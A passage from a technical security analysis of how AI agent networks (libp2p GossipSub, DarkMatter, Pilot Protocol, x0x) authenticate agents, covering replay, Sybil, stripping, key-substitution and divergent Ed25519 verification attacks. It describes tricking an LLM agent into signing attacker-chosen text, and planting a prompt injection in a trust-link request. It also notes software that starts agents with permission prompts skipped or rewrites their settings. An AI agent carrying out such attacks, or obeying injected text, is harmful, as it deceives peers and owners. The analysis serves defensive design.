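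StrictSign doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, because a spammer can sign each message with a fresh key and send them all through one connection. GossipSub's main defence is for each peer to score its neighbours by what they deliver and remove those with negative scores from its mesh. An application can add its own test, called a validator, with three possible results. "Accept" passes the message on, "reject" drops it and penalises the neighbour that delivered it, and "ignore" drops it without that penalty. A neighbour that delivers validly signed spam isn't penalised until a validator rejects it. A penalised spammer can also return under a new peer ID, but GossipSub makes it harder to surround a victim this way, because a peer that trims its mesh keeps at least two neighbours that it chose to contact itself.

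Even with StrictSign, an attacker can replay a signed message after 120 seconds, because peers have by then discarded its identifier. The Go version has an optional validator that stores the highest sequence number from each author and ignores any message whose number isn't higher. It only works with strict signing, since otherwise an attacker could change the number. It also relies on authors counting upwards, and older Rust versions chose sequence numbers at random. The nth random number is the highest so far with probability 1/n, so only about five of such an author's first 100 messages would get through.

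### What checking costs

Every peer on a message's path checks its signature. The processor on which Bernstein and colleagues tested Ed25519 could check about 35,000 signatures a second individually, or 71,000 in batches. At roughly 140 bytes per short message, a flood of about 40 megabits a second would fully occupy that processor if it checked signatures individually, and current processors are faster. The attacker still does less work than the receiver, because random bytes take almost no computation to make and the receiver has to do the calculation to find out that they aren't a signature. When the queue of unchecked messages is full, the Go version drops new arrivals, which may include genuine messages.

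AI agents probably use more computation after the signature check than during it. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, agents run a language model to judge announcements, which takes far more computation than verifying a signature. A validly signed announcement from a worthless key therefore uses more of the receiver's computation than a forged one, which fails the check.

Attackers can also avoid the efficient path by presenting a very large RSA key, which could exhaust the resources of older Python versions of libp2p, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1536* (2026). The signature policy covers only published messages, but peers also exchange lists of message identifiers and topic subscriptions, which carry no author's signature. In the JavaScript version, one packet could hold about 180,000 identifiers and block the receiving program for around 200 milliseconds, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49866*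 (2026). The software limited how often each peer could do this with one type of list, but about ten Sybil peers together could stall the program completely. A single peer could also fill the receiver's memory by endlessly subscribing to new topics.

### Networks that forbid these signatures

Base is a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. One machine, the sequencer, orders transactions and publishes blocks, which other nodes pass along through GossipSub so that they arrive sooner than they would through Ethereum. Nodes need to know that a block came from the sequencer, but not which computer first put it on the network. Base's *P2P* therefore requires StrictNoSign, with the sequencer's signature inside the data instead.

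The specification gives two reasons. The first is privacy, since messages no longer name the peer that published them. The second is redundancy, since a sequencer can sign blocks with one key and publish them from several machines, each with its own separate network key. If one machine fails or is attacked, another can take over without any change by receivers. Under StrictSign's default settings, by contrast, the key that identifies a machine on the network also identifies the author.

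A node receives the sequencer's public key with its software and applies a series of tests to each block, starting with those that need the least computation. It rejects a block that is malformed, more than 60 seconds old, more than 5 seconds in the future, or at least the sixth different block at the same height in the chain. It then checks the signature. The limit on blocks at one height also restricts someone who has stolen the sequencer's key, whose blocks would pass the signature check.

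Base's format also prevents stripping. The first 65 bytes of the data are always the signature, so if a relay deletes them, the receiver reads the next 65 bytes as the signature and the check fails. An agent network that moved its signatures into the data but made them optional would make stripping possible again.

Forbidding the libp2p fields, rather than ignoring them, keeps all messages in the same form. Base identifies a message by a hash of its content, so two copies with different names attached would count as the same message, and peers could end up holding different versions of it. If some peers add their names, those who don't also have less privacy because they are hidden among fewer others. Vac requires StrictNoSign for the Waku messaging protocol so that nobody can link a message to its publisher. But the policy only removes the name from the message, so an observer connected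 to many peers might still work out the origin from who sent it first.

Base is an easier case than most agent networks because it has only one author to authenticate, and a node that receives bad blocks can fall back on slower data from Ethereum. An agent that has already paid an invoice may have no such fallback. Agents can still do as Base does and use one key for the machine's connections and another for the agent's statements, provided that relays also verify the agent's signatures to stop forgeries early.

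### Signatures on which verifiers disagree

Peers need to agree on which signatures are valid, whichever layer checks them. With Ed25519 they may disagree, because some software checks the equation S·B = R + k·A directly and some multiplies both sides by 8 first. A dishonest signer can make signatures that pass the multiplied check but fail the direct one.

This is possible because the curve has 8 × L points, and only L of them are multiples of B. Every point is the sum of a multiple of B and one of eight leftover points. Multiplying a leftover point T by 8 always gives zero, so the multiplied equation cannot be used to detect whether someone has added T to a signature.

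The toy version with powers of 2 modulo 23 has the same feature. Only 11 of the 22 nonzero numbers are powers of 2. The number 22 is one of the others, and its square is 1, so squaring both sides does the job of multiplying by 8. The agent with public key 13 earlier published R = 16. Now it multiplies this by 22 and publishes the result, which is 7. If the hash again gives k = 5, S is still 6, and the two checks go as follows:

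- **Plain:** 2^6 = 18, but 7 × 13^5 = 7 × 4 = 5. The signature fails.
- **Squared:** 18² = 2 and 5² = 2. The signature passes.

Cinal and Sobolewski (2025) call such signatures contentious in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*. Making one requires the private key, so they can't be used to forge someone else's messages, but anyone can make them with their own key. A signer can instead put T in the public key. De Valence calculates in *It’s 255:19AM. Do you know what your validation criteria are?* that the plain check then passes only when k is a multiple of 8, or about one time in eight. By trying different wordings or nonces, the signer can choose which messages every peer will accept and which only some will.

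In 2020 de Valence ran 196 specially made signatures through a range of Ed25519 software and found that it split into several incompatible groups. Only one existing program, Bouncycastle, followed the specification. The popular library libsodium had changed its rules in a minor update, so two versions of it could disagree. *Taming the many EdDSAs* (Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko, 2020) likewise found that most libraries departed from the latest recommendations. It helps libp2p that Go's standard library and the ordinary mode of ed25519-dalek, a common Rust library, fell into the same group.

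Checking signatures in batches can also cause disagreement. Batching combines many signatures into one equation with random weights, which can double the speed or better. Without the multiplication by 8, the weights cancel the leftover points only some of the time, so the same program can accept a signature once and reject it the next time.

### Penalties for honest relays

When two agents talk directly, a contentious signature is a minor problem, because the message fails and the sender is at fault. In GossipSub, peers that forward the message can be penalised for it. A malicious agent could connect only to peers that use the multiplied equation. Those peers would accept and forward its messages, but any neighbours using the plain equation would reject them and lower the forwarding peers' scores. With enough such messages, honest peers would remove each other from their meshes, while the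 attacker kept a good score with its own neighbours.

Cinal and Sobolewski analyse the danger for blockchains rather than for GossipSub scores. In their example, 60% of a network's computing power uses the multiplied equation and 40% uses the plain one. A contentious signature in a block splits the network, and an attacker then needs a little over 30% of the original power, instead of more than 50%, to control the larger part. Agents that vote would have a similar problem. If four votes are evenly split and the fifth has a contentious signature, some agents will count a majority and others a tie.

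A network can avoid all this by making everyone use the same rule. The cryptocurrency Zcash chose the multiplied equation, which according to de Valence adds 1–2% to the computation for a single check and makes batch checks reliable. Ghosh chose the plain equation for PCM and bans public keys that consist only of a leftover point. The simplest such key is zero, which corresponds to the public key 1 in the toy version. With that key, the signature R = 1, S = 0 passes for every message, since 2^0 = 1 and 1 × 1^k = 1. An agent that registered such a key could later disown anything it had signed, because anyone could have produced the signature.

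Cinal and Sobolewski argue that the standards were always meant to make the multiplied equation decisive, and they propose giving the plain version its own name and identifier so that the two can't be confused. Until a network's peers all follow one rule, they could at least use "ignore" instead of "reject" for signatures that pass only the multiplied equation. Some agents would still miss those messages, but honest relays would not lose standing for passing them on.

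## DarkMatter: the public key as the agent's name

DarkMatter is a small open-source network for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. It runs as a server for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving language models outside tools), so an agent sends a message by calling a tool. Its developer, DanielJLosey (2026), announced it on 13 March 2026, shortly after Meta bought Moltbook, in a post that received one point and no comments. The developer called the project early-stage and argued that communication between agents shouldn't depend on a platform that someone can buy or shut down.

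Like a libp2p peer, a DarkMatter agent has a self-certifying identifier. Its ID is its Ed25519 public key, written as 64 hexadecimal digits, and the agent has no other lasting name. PyPI's *recent updates for dmagent* (2026), the release list for the DarkMatter package, shows 40 releases in 64 hours that March, so a security property of one version may not hold for another. The only evidence for these properties is the developer's own documentation.

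### One message from sender to receiver

On its first run, DarkMatter 0.3.3 creates a private key, which it calls a passport, and stores it in the project folder as `.darkmatter/passport.key`. A second session that uses the same passport attaches to the first one's server and shares its ID. DarkMatter can also start a separate agent process with the same passport to answer an incoming message. The key therefore identifies a project folder more than a running model. People can also have passports, through a web page called a WormHole, so a recipient can't tell from an ID whether a person or a model wrote a message.

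When agent A sends a message to agent B, A's software signs it with the passport, under a label that states the signature's purpose. B's software checks the signature against the key it has stored for A, rejects the message if its timestamp is more than five minutes old, and searches a cache of 10,000 recent messages for a duplicate.

In version 0.3.3, B rejects unsigned messages from any peer whose key it knows. Once B knows A's key, an attacker can't get a forged message from A accepted by removing the signature, as it could under libp2p's LaxSign policy. The rule didn't cover peers whose keys B didn't know. According to the documentation for DarkMatter 0.5.3, agents sign all their traffic.

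A forged message could do a lot of harm. When version 0.3.3 starts Claude Code to answer a message, it skips permission prompts, so the new process can read and write files without approval. Version 0.5.3 added an optional sandbox that stops the process from writing to the rest of the user's home directory.

### What the purpose labels prevent

Version 0.5.3 has eight purpose labels, or "signing domains", which do the same job as the tag in open_agent_id. The blockchain project Oasis, for example, hashes such a label together with the message and signs the hash.

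DarkMatter agents sign both ordinary messages and notices that tell peers about a new network address. If the signed text had no label to distinguish the two, an attacker could ask agent A to repeat, word for word, a notice giving the attacker's address as A's. A language model might well comply, and A's software would sign the reply. The attacker could then send the signed text to A's peers as an address notice, and they would start sending messages meant for A to the attacker.

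With labels, A's signature covers the message label plus the text. The peers check the signature against the address label plus the text, get a different hash and reject the notice. Even without labels, the attack would work only if a message and a notice could have the same layout, but with labels the designers don't need to prove that this is impossible.

The software has to keep the label separate from what follows it. If two labels were "peer" and "peer-update", then "peer" followed by a message starting with "-update" would produce the same bytes as "peer-update" followed by the rest of that message. Labels of equal length avoid this. Labels don't prevent deception within a single purpose, such as tricking A into writing "I approve the refund".

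DarkMatter 0.3.3 uses a similar label, `darkmatter-solana-v1`, to derive an agent's Solana wallet from its passport. Without this step, the same Ed25519 key could sign both messages and payments.

### How many messages a receiver must remember

The cache stops every replay only if it can hold all the messages that arrive in five minutes. With 10,000 entries and a window of 300 seconds, the limit is

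10,000 / 300 ≈ 33 messages a second.

At higher rates, new entries push out old ones whose messages are still recent enough to pass the time check, so an attacker can resend those messages. Versions 0.3.3 and 0.5.3 both limit incoming traffic to 30 requests a minute from each peer and 200 a minute in total, far below those rates.

| Situation | Messages per second | How long the cache remembers a message | Time left for a replay |
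|---|---|---|---|
| Total limit reached | 3.3 | 50 minutes | None |
| 50 peers at their individual limits, with no total limit | 25 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | None |
| Break-even rate | 33.3 | 5 minutes | None |
| Limits removed, heavy traffic | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

The default maximum is fifty connections, so the individual limits alone would be enough. The margin is smaller if receivers also accept timestamps up to five minutes in the future, as open_agent_id recommends. A message stamped five minutes ahead would stay valid for ten minutes, and the break-even rate would fall to about 17 messages a second. Only the total limit would then be low enough. Operators can change the limits, and one who allows more than 2,000 messages a minute in total needs a bigger cache.

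A restart is probably a more realistic weakness. Version 0.3.3 saves an agent's connections, trust scores and conversation history to disk, but the list of saved data doesn't include the replay cache. If a restart empties the cache, an attacker can replay any message from the previous five minutes. The software could prevent this by refusing messages with timestamps from before it started.

The total limit can also make genuine messages fail, because seven peers that each send 30 messages a minute exceed it together. One person can easily create seven keys, although B would have to accept each one as a connection before it counted as a peer.

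### What pinning protects

According to the documentation of DarkMatter 0.5.3, key pinning after first contact "makes impersonation cryptographically impossible". The documentation of version 0.11.8, from 12 March 2026, still lists pinning but no longer includes that claim.

The claim is true of later contacts as long as A's key stays secret. Since the ID is the key, nobody can use A's ID with a different key. Pinning matters for the other details B associates with A, such as its display name and address. If another key turns up under A's name or at A's address, B can tell that it isn't the pinned key. A can also move to a new address without losing its identity. If someone gives B a false address for A, the machine there can't sign as A.

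Pinning doesn't show that B's first contact was with the right agent. In version 0.3.3, agents announce themselves on the local network every 30 seconds, and B sees a list of names, addresses and short descriptions such as "Code reviewer, security focus". Anyone on the network can copy another agent's name and description. If B connects to an impostor, it pins the impostor's key and will then treat the real reviewer as an unknown agent.

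A machine between agents A and B can substitute its own key for the one each agent sends the other, then read and re-sign every message that passes through. Both agents see valid signatures from the keys they pinned.

Comparing the whole ID over a channel the attacker doesn't control would expose either trick, but people tend to shorten long strings. One peer in the documentation's examples is named "agent-7f3a". Four hexadecimal digits have 65,536 possible values, so an attacker has to generate about that many key pairs to find one whose ID starts with 7f3a. This takes about 0.6 seconds on the processor Bernstein and colleagues used in 2011. Matching eight digits would take about 11 hours on the same processor.

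DarkMatter does offer some evidence about strangers. When an unknown agent asks to connect, B's software asks B's existing peers for their impressions of it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their impressions help if they are honest and have dealt with the same key before. A new agent has almost no peers to ask. By default, version 0.11.8 connects it to a server that helps it find other agents, run by DarkMatter's maker, LoseyLabs. That server could introduce an impostor, but it couldn't impersonate an agent whose ID the new agent already knew.

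A 2026 draft at the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, bases trust on keys that people exchange in person. It also includes a challenge to check that the same person has just approved a signature on the device that holds the key. People could use this when they first connect their agents, but they couldn't approve every message an agent sends on its own.

### Losing the key

If an operator deletes the only copy of a passport, nobody can sign as that agent again. The operator can make a new key, but peers will treat it as belonging to an agent they don't know. DarkMatter 0.3.3 also names the file that stores an agent's connections and history after the agent's public key, so an agent with a new passport starts with no record of its old peers.

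The agent also has to earn its peers' trust again. Under version 0.11.8, an agent that receives a payment should pass 1% of it to an older agent. If it does, the payer raises the receiving agent's trust score by 0.05. If a new key starts at zero, it has to pass on the 1% six times to reach 0.3, the trust level required to share a piece of knowledge in an example from the 0.3.3 documentation. The replacement also can't collect these 1% payments until it is older than the agents paying them. Age counts from the latest of up to three dates, and a new key resets them all: when a peer first recorded the agent, when its wallet was first used, and when it linked the wallet to its ID.

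Losing its reputation hurts an honest agent but helps a dishonest agent whose reputation is bad. Version 0.5.3 automatically removes peers whose trust has been negative for more than an hour, but their operators can return with new keys and no history. B therefore has good reason to be wary of every new key, including an honest agent's replacement.

Theft is worse than loss because the thief and the owner can both sign as the same agent. In version 0.11.8, the thief can also derive the wallet and take its money. In the latest release found, DarkMatter 3.22.1 of 10 October 2026, the passport no longer controls the wallet, but a thief may be able to read old messages that remain in a Git repository (a project folder with its full history).

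Version 3.22.1 can create a statement that links an old passport to a new one, signed with both keys. Requiring the new key's signature stops the old key's holder from naming someone else's key as the successor without that person's consent. However, an operator who has lost the old key can't make the statement, and a thief who has the old key can make one that names the thief's own key. The statement therefore works best for a planned change while the old key is still safe. Even then, the operator has to move each peer relationship by hand. Other protocols let an agent keep its name when its key changes. INK does this by replacing the key that peers have stored, and KERI does it by committing to the next key in advance.

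### Connecting without exchanging keys

The main way to connect in DarkMatter version 3.22.1 has "no keys to exchange". Agents find each other by being on the same machine or network, or by working from the same repository. The software still signs and encrypts messages, but it handles the keys itself, and an agent no longer needs a familiar key to connect. The older kind of connection is still available as "passport mail".

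| Connection | What admits a sender | Whose authority its messages carry by default |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | Running under the same user account | The owner's |
| Same network | Being on a Wi-Fi network with a password, or a wired network | The owner's, unless someone has marked the network as public |
| Same repository | Permission to change the repository | None |
| Passport mail | A key that the receiver has accepted | None |

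This makes losing a key much less serious. A machine that can still change the repository can presumably make a new key and rejoin, and the repository's owner can shut out a lost laptop by withdrawing its permission to change the repository.

DarkMatter's documentation warns that anyone who joins a network marked as home can send messages with the owner's authority. That includes a guest or an infected computer. A Wi-Fi password therefore works like a bearer token, and on a wired network, plugging in a cable is enough. An agent that receives such a message is supposed to cooperate without asking the owner each time, except before steps such as deleting data, spending money or sharing secrets. The agent that installs DarkMatter is supposed to judge whether a network is private or shared, but messages carry the owner's authority even if it never makes that judgment.

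This release also lets a sender address a message to "mac mini" instead of an exact ID. The software then picks a matching agent, preferring idle agents to busy ones. It accepts whatever names and statuses other machines report for their agents, so a hostile computer on the network could call itself "mac mini", always report that it is idle, and receive messages meant for a busier machine. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the sender would encrypt the message for the impostor's key.

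Passport mail gives better evidence of which key sent a message, but its messages carry no authority by default. This is sensible because the key alone doesn't show who owns the agent. A public agent can provide some evidence of its ownership by publishing a signed card in a GitHub repository. DarkMatter's search ignores any card that doesn't name the repository it was found in, so an impostor can't simply copy another agent's card. A receiver that checks the card learns that the key's holder probably also controls that GitHub account, but not who owns the account.

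## Pilot Protocol: agent keys held in a central registry

Pilot Protocol gives each agent a numerical address, such as 0:0000.0000.0005, and a central registry records the agent's public key under that address. An agent can therefore replace its key and keep its address, but its peers depend on the registry for the right key. A DarkMatter agent's name, by contrast, is its public key, so a peer that knows the name already has the key.

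*Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026) specifies an overlay network that gives agents their own addresses and carries their traffic inside ordinary internet packets. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. It was an individual submission with no official standing, but Pilot Protocol's documentation calls it the authoritative description of the message format. The first version appeared on 14 March 2026 and was revised on 6 April. No later revision has turned up, and the April revision has an expiry date of 8 October. A promotional article, The Next Web's *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own* (2026), put the network at 250,000 agents in July.

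### How agents reach each other

Each machine runs a daemon, a background program that sends and receives messages for the agent. The daemon reports its internet address to the registry. Most home and office machines are behind a router that blocks unexpected incoming traffic, so a second central service, the beacon, prompts two daemons to send packets to each other at the same moment. Each router then treats the other side's packets as replies. If three direct attempts fail, the daemons send their traffic through the beacon instead.

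*pilotprotocol* (2026), the introduction to Pilot Protocol's software, lists the relay as a fallback for application data, so its claim that this data flows "never through a central server" isn't quite true. The beacon, or any other machine on the route, could try to alter what it forwards, so each daemon needs evidence of who is at the other end.

### Signing a temporary encryption key

Two daemons first agree on an encryption key using a method called X25519. Each makes a temporary key pair and sends the other its public half. Each then combines its private half with the public half it received, which gives both the same secret.

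A small example with powers of 2 modulo 23 shows how. Agent A picks the private number 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. Agent B picks 5 and sends 2^5 = 9. A computes 9^3 = 16, and B computes 8^5 = 16. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees the two numbers sent can't work out the shared result.

A relay that can change the messages can pick its own private number, 2, and replace both public numbers with 2^2 = 4. A then computes 4^3 = 18 and B computes 4^5 = 12. The relay can compute both secrets, since 8^2 = 18 and 9^2 = 12. It can then decrypt everything A sends, read or change it, and encrypt it again for B.

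The draft's authenticated exchange prevents this with an Ed25519 signature. A joins the word "auth", its node number (the part of its address that identifies the agent) and its temporary public key, then signs the result with its permanent Ed25519 key. The relay can still replace the 8 with a 4, but it can't produce A's signature on the 4.

The same packet contains A's Ed25519 public key, but a relay could substitute its own key and sign with it. B therefore has to compare the key in the packet with the one the registry lists for A's node number. The JavaScript version of GossipSub lacked a similar check for RSA keys.

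A's signature doesn't cover a time or the intended recipient, so an attacker could record the packet and send it again months later. The attacker would gain little without the private half of A's temporary key, which is also needed to compute the shared secret. An attacker who stole that half could use it with the recorded packet to pose as A until A changed its permanent key. According to the draft, a daemon makes its temporary key at startup, so one that runs for weeks would keep the same key in memory for weeks. Pilot Protocol's *Zero-Dependency Encryption*, an article on the project's blog, describes a new temporary key for every connection, which would give an attacker less time to steal each one.

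Once the connection is up, each packet from A carries a tag computed with the shared key instead of a signature. The tag shows B that the packet came from someone who holds that key, but as with other encrypted connections, it proves nothing to a third agent. An agent that needs lasting proof has to sign its messages separately.

The tunnel does stop replays without using clocks. Every packet has a number, and B tracks which of the latest 256 numbers it has received. If the highest so far is 1,000, B refuses a second copy of packet 900, and it refuses packet 700 even if no copy has arrived before.

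The daemon holds the Ed25519 key and accepts commands from any program that can open its local socket, which only one user account on the machine can do. Malware running under that account can send messages as the agent without reading the key. Teodor recommends running the daemon under its own account.

### Falling back to weaker connections

The draft allows two weaker kinds of connection. A daemon with no saved Ed25519 identity uses the key exchange without the signature. If a peer doesn't answer the key exchange, the two communicate in plaintext without authentication.

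| How the connection starts | What an eavesdropper learns | What a machine that can alter traffic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed key exchange | Which nodes are communicating | Block traffic |
| Unsigned key exchange | Which nodes are communicating | Substitute its own keys at the start, then read and change everything |
| No key exchange | Everything | Read and change everything |

An attacker on the route could force the connection into plaintext by discarding the key-exchange packets, because each daemon falls back to plaintext when its peer doesn't answer. The attacker could then change the text and recompute the packet's checksum, which only detects accidental damage. An attacker can similarly avoid the signature check under libp2p's LaxSign by stripping the signatures.

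An impostor could pose as A without being on the route between A and B. It could send B plaintext packets with A's node number in the sender field and ignore B's attempts to exchange keys. This is an inference from the fallback rule, and some versions of the software may refuse such packets.

Elsewhere, the draft requires encryption for all deployments on the internet. A daemon following that requirement would have to refuse the fallback there, but the fallback rule has no exception for this case. A simple fix would be to require the signed exchange with any node whose public key is in the registry.

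The software's July 2026 package list still describes Ed25519 authentication as an optional part of the key exchange. According to Pilot Protocol's *CLI Reference*, an operator can turn encryption off and can run a command to see which current peers have encrypted and authenticated connections. An agent could run this command before sending anything sensitive.

The blog article describes the connection using only the unsigned exchange, in which, according to the article, the beacon sees only "opaque ciphertext". That is true if the beacon only forwards packets, but a dishonest beacon could swap the temporary keys, and only the signed exchange would prevent this.

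### Three routes to a trust link

Agents are private by default, and two agents can't exchange messages until they have a trust link. To get one, A sends B a request with a written justification. The draft gives three ways for the request to succeed:

- **Mutual request:** A and B have each asked for a link with the other, so the software approves it automatically.
- **Shared network:** both belong to the same smaller network within Pilot, so the software approves it automatically. The global network that every agent joins doesn't count.
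- **Manual approval:** B's operator reads the request and accepts or rejects it.

The second route makes sense for a company network with controlled membership. But on 26 April, Pilot Protocol's *Changelog* (2026) announced 30 networks that any agent can join, including one called "science". If the draft's rule applies to them, a stranger can join "science" and then get a trust link with any other member just by asking. Under the draft's privacy rules, the registry will also give the stranger a member's internet address.

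Manual approval doesn't guarantee that a person made a decision. An operator can set the daemon to accept every request, and the software approves a built-in list of service agents on first contact. An agent that can run Pilot's commands could also approve requests itself.

A trust link is therefore weak evidence of who is behind an agent. The operator does not have to give an email address, and if none is given, the software generates one from a fingerprint of the public key. The registry can connect a node to an account with an outside login service, such as a company's staff directory. That would be much better evidence of who is responsible for the agent, but the draft makes it optional too.

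### What a dishonest relay could do

Requests to private agents go through the registry, and the sender has to sign them. To send a request to node 9, node 5 signs the text "handshake:5:9". The signature doesn't cover the justification, the time or any unique number, so all of node 5's requests to node 9 carry the same signature until node 5 changes its key.

The attacks below are inferences from the draft's wording, not reported incidents. Each assumes that the relay has seen one genuine request from A to B.

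The relay could change the justification. A might write "weekly sales figures", and B's operator might read "your owner asked me to take over billing" in a request that still has a valid signature from A. If a language model reviews the requests B receives, the relay could put a prompt injection in the justification.

It could also resend the request after the two agents had ended their link. To B, this would look like a new request from A. If B had by then sent its own request, B's software could treat the two requests as mutual and approve the link without asking anyone, even if A no longer wanted the link.

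The draft also gives only one format for signed handshake messages. If the software uses it for replies as well, B signs the same text, "handshake:9:5", whether it refuses or approves, and the relay could present either reply as the other. If the relay presented a refusal as an approval, A would wrongly treat the link as approved. This probably does less harm, since B's daemon should still refuse A's messages.

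The relay can't redirect A's request to node 12, because the signed text names node 9, and it can't forge a request from an agent that never made one. The relay is part of the registry, and anyone who controls the whole registry can mount stronger attacks, so the weak signature matters most if an attacker controls only the relaying function or obtains old requests from a log. Signing the message type, the justification, an expiry time and a unique identifier would prevent all three attacks if B checked them.

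### Who creates the key pair

According to the draft, each node "receives an Ed25519 keypair from the registry" when it registers. Teodor-Ioan Calin, who wrote the draft, had said two months earlier in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) that each agent generates its own key pair.

Who can sign as the agent depends on who makes its key pair. If A makes its own, the private key never has to leave A's machine, and the registry needs only the public key. If the registry makes the pair, it has the private key at least briefly, and peers have to trust that it kept no copy. A registry that did keep copies would be as vulnerable to a single leak as Moltbook's database.

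Whether the registry has a copy of agent A's private key also determines whether peers can detect an impostor. A dishonest registry can always list a false public key for A, but a peer that remembers the real one will notice the change. If the registry has the private key, it can produce signatures that no peer can tell from A's. A's signature would then be weak evidence in a dispute, because A could plausibly blame the registry.

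Most of the project's other documents fit Calin's version better. Pilot Protocol's *Core Concepts* describes a key pair stored in a file on the agent's machine, with only the public key sent to the registry. The command for replacing a key generates the new pair in the local daemon. Pilot Protocol's *common* (2026), a code library published in May, includes a function that creates Ed25519 key pairs. The draft's list of what the registry stores mentions public keys but not private ones. The sentence about receiving a key pair may therefore be a mistake, but someone building a registry from the draft alone could follow it and end up with the weaker design. An operator who suspects that the registry generated a key can replace it with one generated locally, which protects later signatures but not earlier ones.

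### When the registry itself is compromised

An attacker who takes over the registry can pose as A. When B looks up A, the registry returns the attacker's public key and internet address. B connects, receives a correctly signed temporary key, and finds that the permanent key matches the registry's listing, so every check in the signed exchange succeeds. If the attacker also gives A a false key for B, it can read or change the messages it passes between them.

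Teodor's draft lists key substitution among the consequences of a compromised registry, along with taking over addresses and collecting data on every node. But the defences it lists mostly address other threats. TLS protects the connection to the registry from outsiders. Signed commands stop one node from changing another's record. Standby copies keep the service available, but they would also copy a false key. An audit log could help investigators afterwards if the attacker hadn't altered it. Teodor leaves sharing the registry among several parties to future work.

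The registry also has an administrator's bearer token, which can authorise changes to a node's record in place of the node's signature. The draft mentions changes to names, visibility and network membership, among others. Someone who stole the token could therefore move a familiar name from A's node to their own without replacing A's key.

Peers could limit the damage by pinning A's key at first contact, as DarkMatter does. A false key from the registry would then work only against peers that had never dealt with A. The draft describes pinning for the registry's TLS certificate but not for agents' keys, and pinning those would interfere with key replacement, one of Pilot's more useful features.

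A single command replaces a key. The daemon generates a new pair, signs the change and destroys the old private key, and the registry keeps the agent's trust links. Rotation is much easier than in DarkMatter, where an operator has to move each relationship by hand. It would also work for peers that pin keys if the registry passed on the signed change, which they could check with the old public key instead of relying on the registry.

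But the old private key is enough to authorise the change, so a thief who has copied it could replace the key before A does. The registry would then list the thief's new key with A's trust links, and A's own key would stop working. There is no command to undo a replacement. The administrator might be able to restore the account, which would be an advantage over a network with no registry, but would need some other way to recognise A's owner.

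According to Pilot Protocol's *Enterprise Phase 3*, the registry also records a key's age and how many times it has changed, and a node can set an expiry date for its own key. The registry rejects expired keys at registration, so an agent that is already registered might keep using an expired key until it next has to register, unless the software makes another check. The node's own signature authorises the expiry date, so someone who stole the key could probably postpone it.

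Whoever runs the registry can also exclude agents, even with no attacker involved. On 30 April 2026, Pilot Protocol stopped supporting software versions older than 1.7.0. About 14,000 nodes were still running versions that couldn't update themselves, and they could no longer register or form trust links until someone updated them by hand. An agent operator can avoid this dependence by running a separate registry, but agents that use it would no longer share a directory with those on the public network.

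### What 626 agents' trust links show

Calin's company, Vulture Labs, develops and runs Pilot, so Calin could study the network using the registry's data. The study uses one snapshot of 626 agents, taken on 11 February 2026. The agents encrypted their messages, so Calin looked only at metadata such as trust links, agents' self-listed skills and whether they were online.

The registry's list contained 1,968 links. In 401 of them, an agent had a link with itself, which accounts for 64% of the agents. That leaves 1,567 links between different agents, or about five per agent:

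2 × 1,567 / 626 ≈ 5.0.

The largest connected group, in which a chain of links joins any two members, had 412 agents (65.8%). Another 66 had no links to other agents.

The links were also heavily clustered, meaning that two agents linked to the same third agent were often linked to each other. Calin's measure of this, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.373, compared with about 0.008 for a random network of the same size and density. A few agents had far more links than the rest, up to 39. Calin compares these patterns to human societies and says that no one designed them.

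A simpler explanation is that operators started agents in batches. If one person sets up four agents and links them all to one another, each has the maximum clustering score of 1, and 62 agents in the study had that score. The registry assigns addresses in order, and Calin found many links between agents with neighbouring addresses. Calin interprets this as agents choosing to link to others that joined at about the same time, but a batch set up by one script would produce the same pattern. In April, Pilot Protocol released 60 ready-made sets of three to five agents with the trust links already in place. These sets came too late to explain the February data, but they show that agents can have links they did not choose.

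The self-links also suggest that scripts created some of the links. One of Calin's explanations is that setup scripts linked each new agent to a fixed list that included the agent itself. If so, the same scripts also linked it to the others on the list, and those links are not evidence of whom the agent preferred to trust.

Calin also takes the registry's 149,170 requests, about 238 per agent, as a sign of active participation. But each agent automatically contacts the registry every 30 seconds to show that it is still running, so an idle agent would make 238 requests in about two hours.

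### Whether agents joined on their own

The study claims that most of the agents were OpenClaw assistants that found, installed and joined Pilot "without human intervention". The data Calin describes can't establish this, because it doesn't record who ran the installer or which agents were running OpenClaw. Calin writes that people had set up a minority of the agents for tests or research, but also that these were indistinguishable from the others in the metadata, so the metadata can't show that they were a minority. Vulture Labs may have had other evidence, but the study doesn't present any.

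One of Calin's explanations for the 264 agents that listed no skills is that their operators may have chosen not to declare any. This fits poorly with the claim, because those operators would then have been involved in setting up their agents. All 626 agents were also online in the snapshot, which seems more typical of managed servers than of assistants on people's laptops, although the registry may remove nodes that go offline.

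A middle possibility is that an agent runs the installer because it read instructions to do so. ClawHub, a site where OpenClaw agents get add-on instructions called skills, has a skill for Pilot. The site's security review raised concerns that the skill recommends downloading a program and running it immediately. An agent that followed this advice could join without a person approving it, but someone wrote the advice, and the agent's owner may have installed the skill.

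By July, Pilot's software was also adding such instructions itself. Unless an operator turns this off, the daemon edits the settings of OpenClaw, Claude Code and similar programs to tell their agents to try Pilot's tools before searching the web. This happens only after Pilot is installed, so it can't explain how an agent first joined, but it makes later activity on the network poor evidence of what agents would choose for themselves. Pilot Protocol warns that an attacker who took control of its instruction collection could influence the agents that read it. Those agents would still sign with their own keys, and the registry's records would still be correct.

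Installation logs could help determine how the 626 agents joined, if they recorded what each agent had read and which commands it ran. Interviews with operators could also help, like those Lai, Woemmel and colleagues held with people behind Moltbook's agents. But many of Pilot's operators would be hard to find because the registry doesn't require a real email address.

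## x0x: separate keys for machine, agent and person

x0x, a network built by Saorsa Labs in Scotland, has no registry like Pilot's. As in DarkMatter, an agent's name comes from its own key. x0x also gives a key to the machine the agent runs on, and it lets a person add another, so a receiver may be able to check more than the agent's key.

Agents publish messages to topics and peers relay them, much as in libp2p. x0x 0.34.2 drops any message with a missing or invalid signature and never relays it, as under libp2p's StrictSign policy. The sender gets no error, so an agent with faulty signing software may not notice that nobody is receiving its messages.

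### What each key does

x0x runs as a background program, which creates a machine key and an agent key when it first starts. x0x's *Identity Architecture*, from version 0.19.47, describes the keys as follows:

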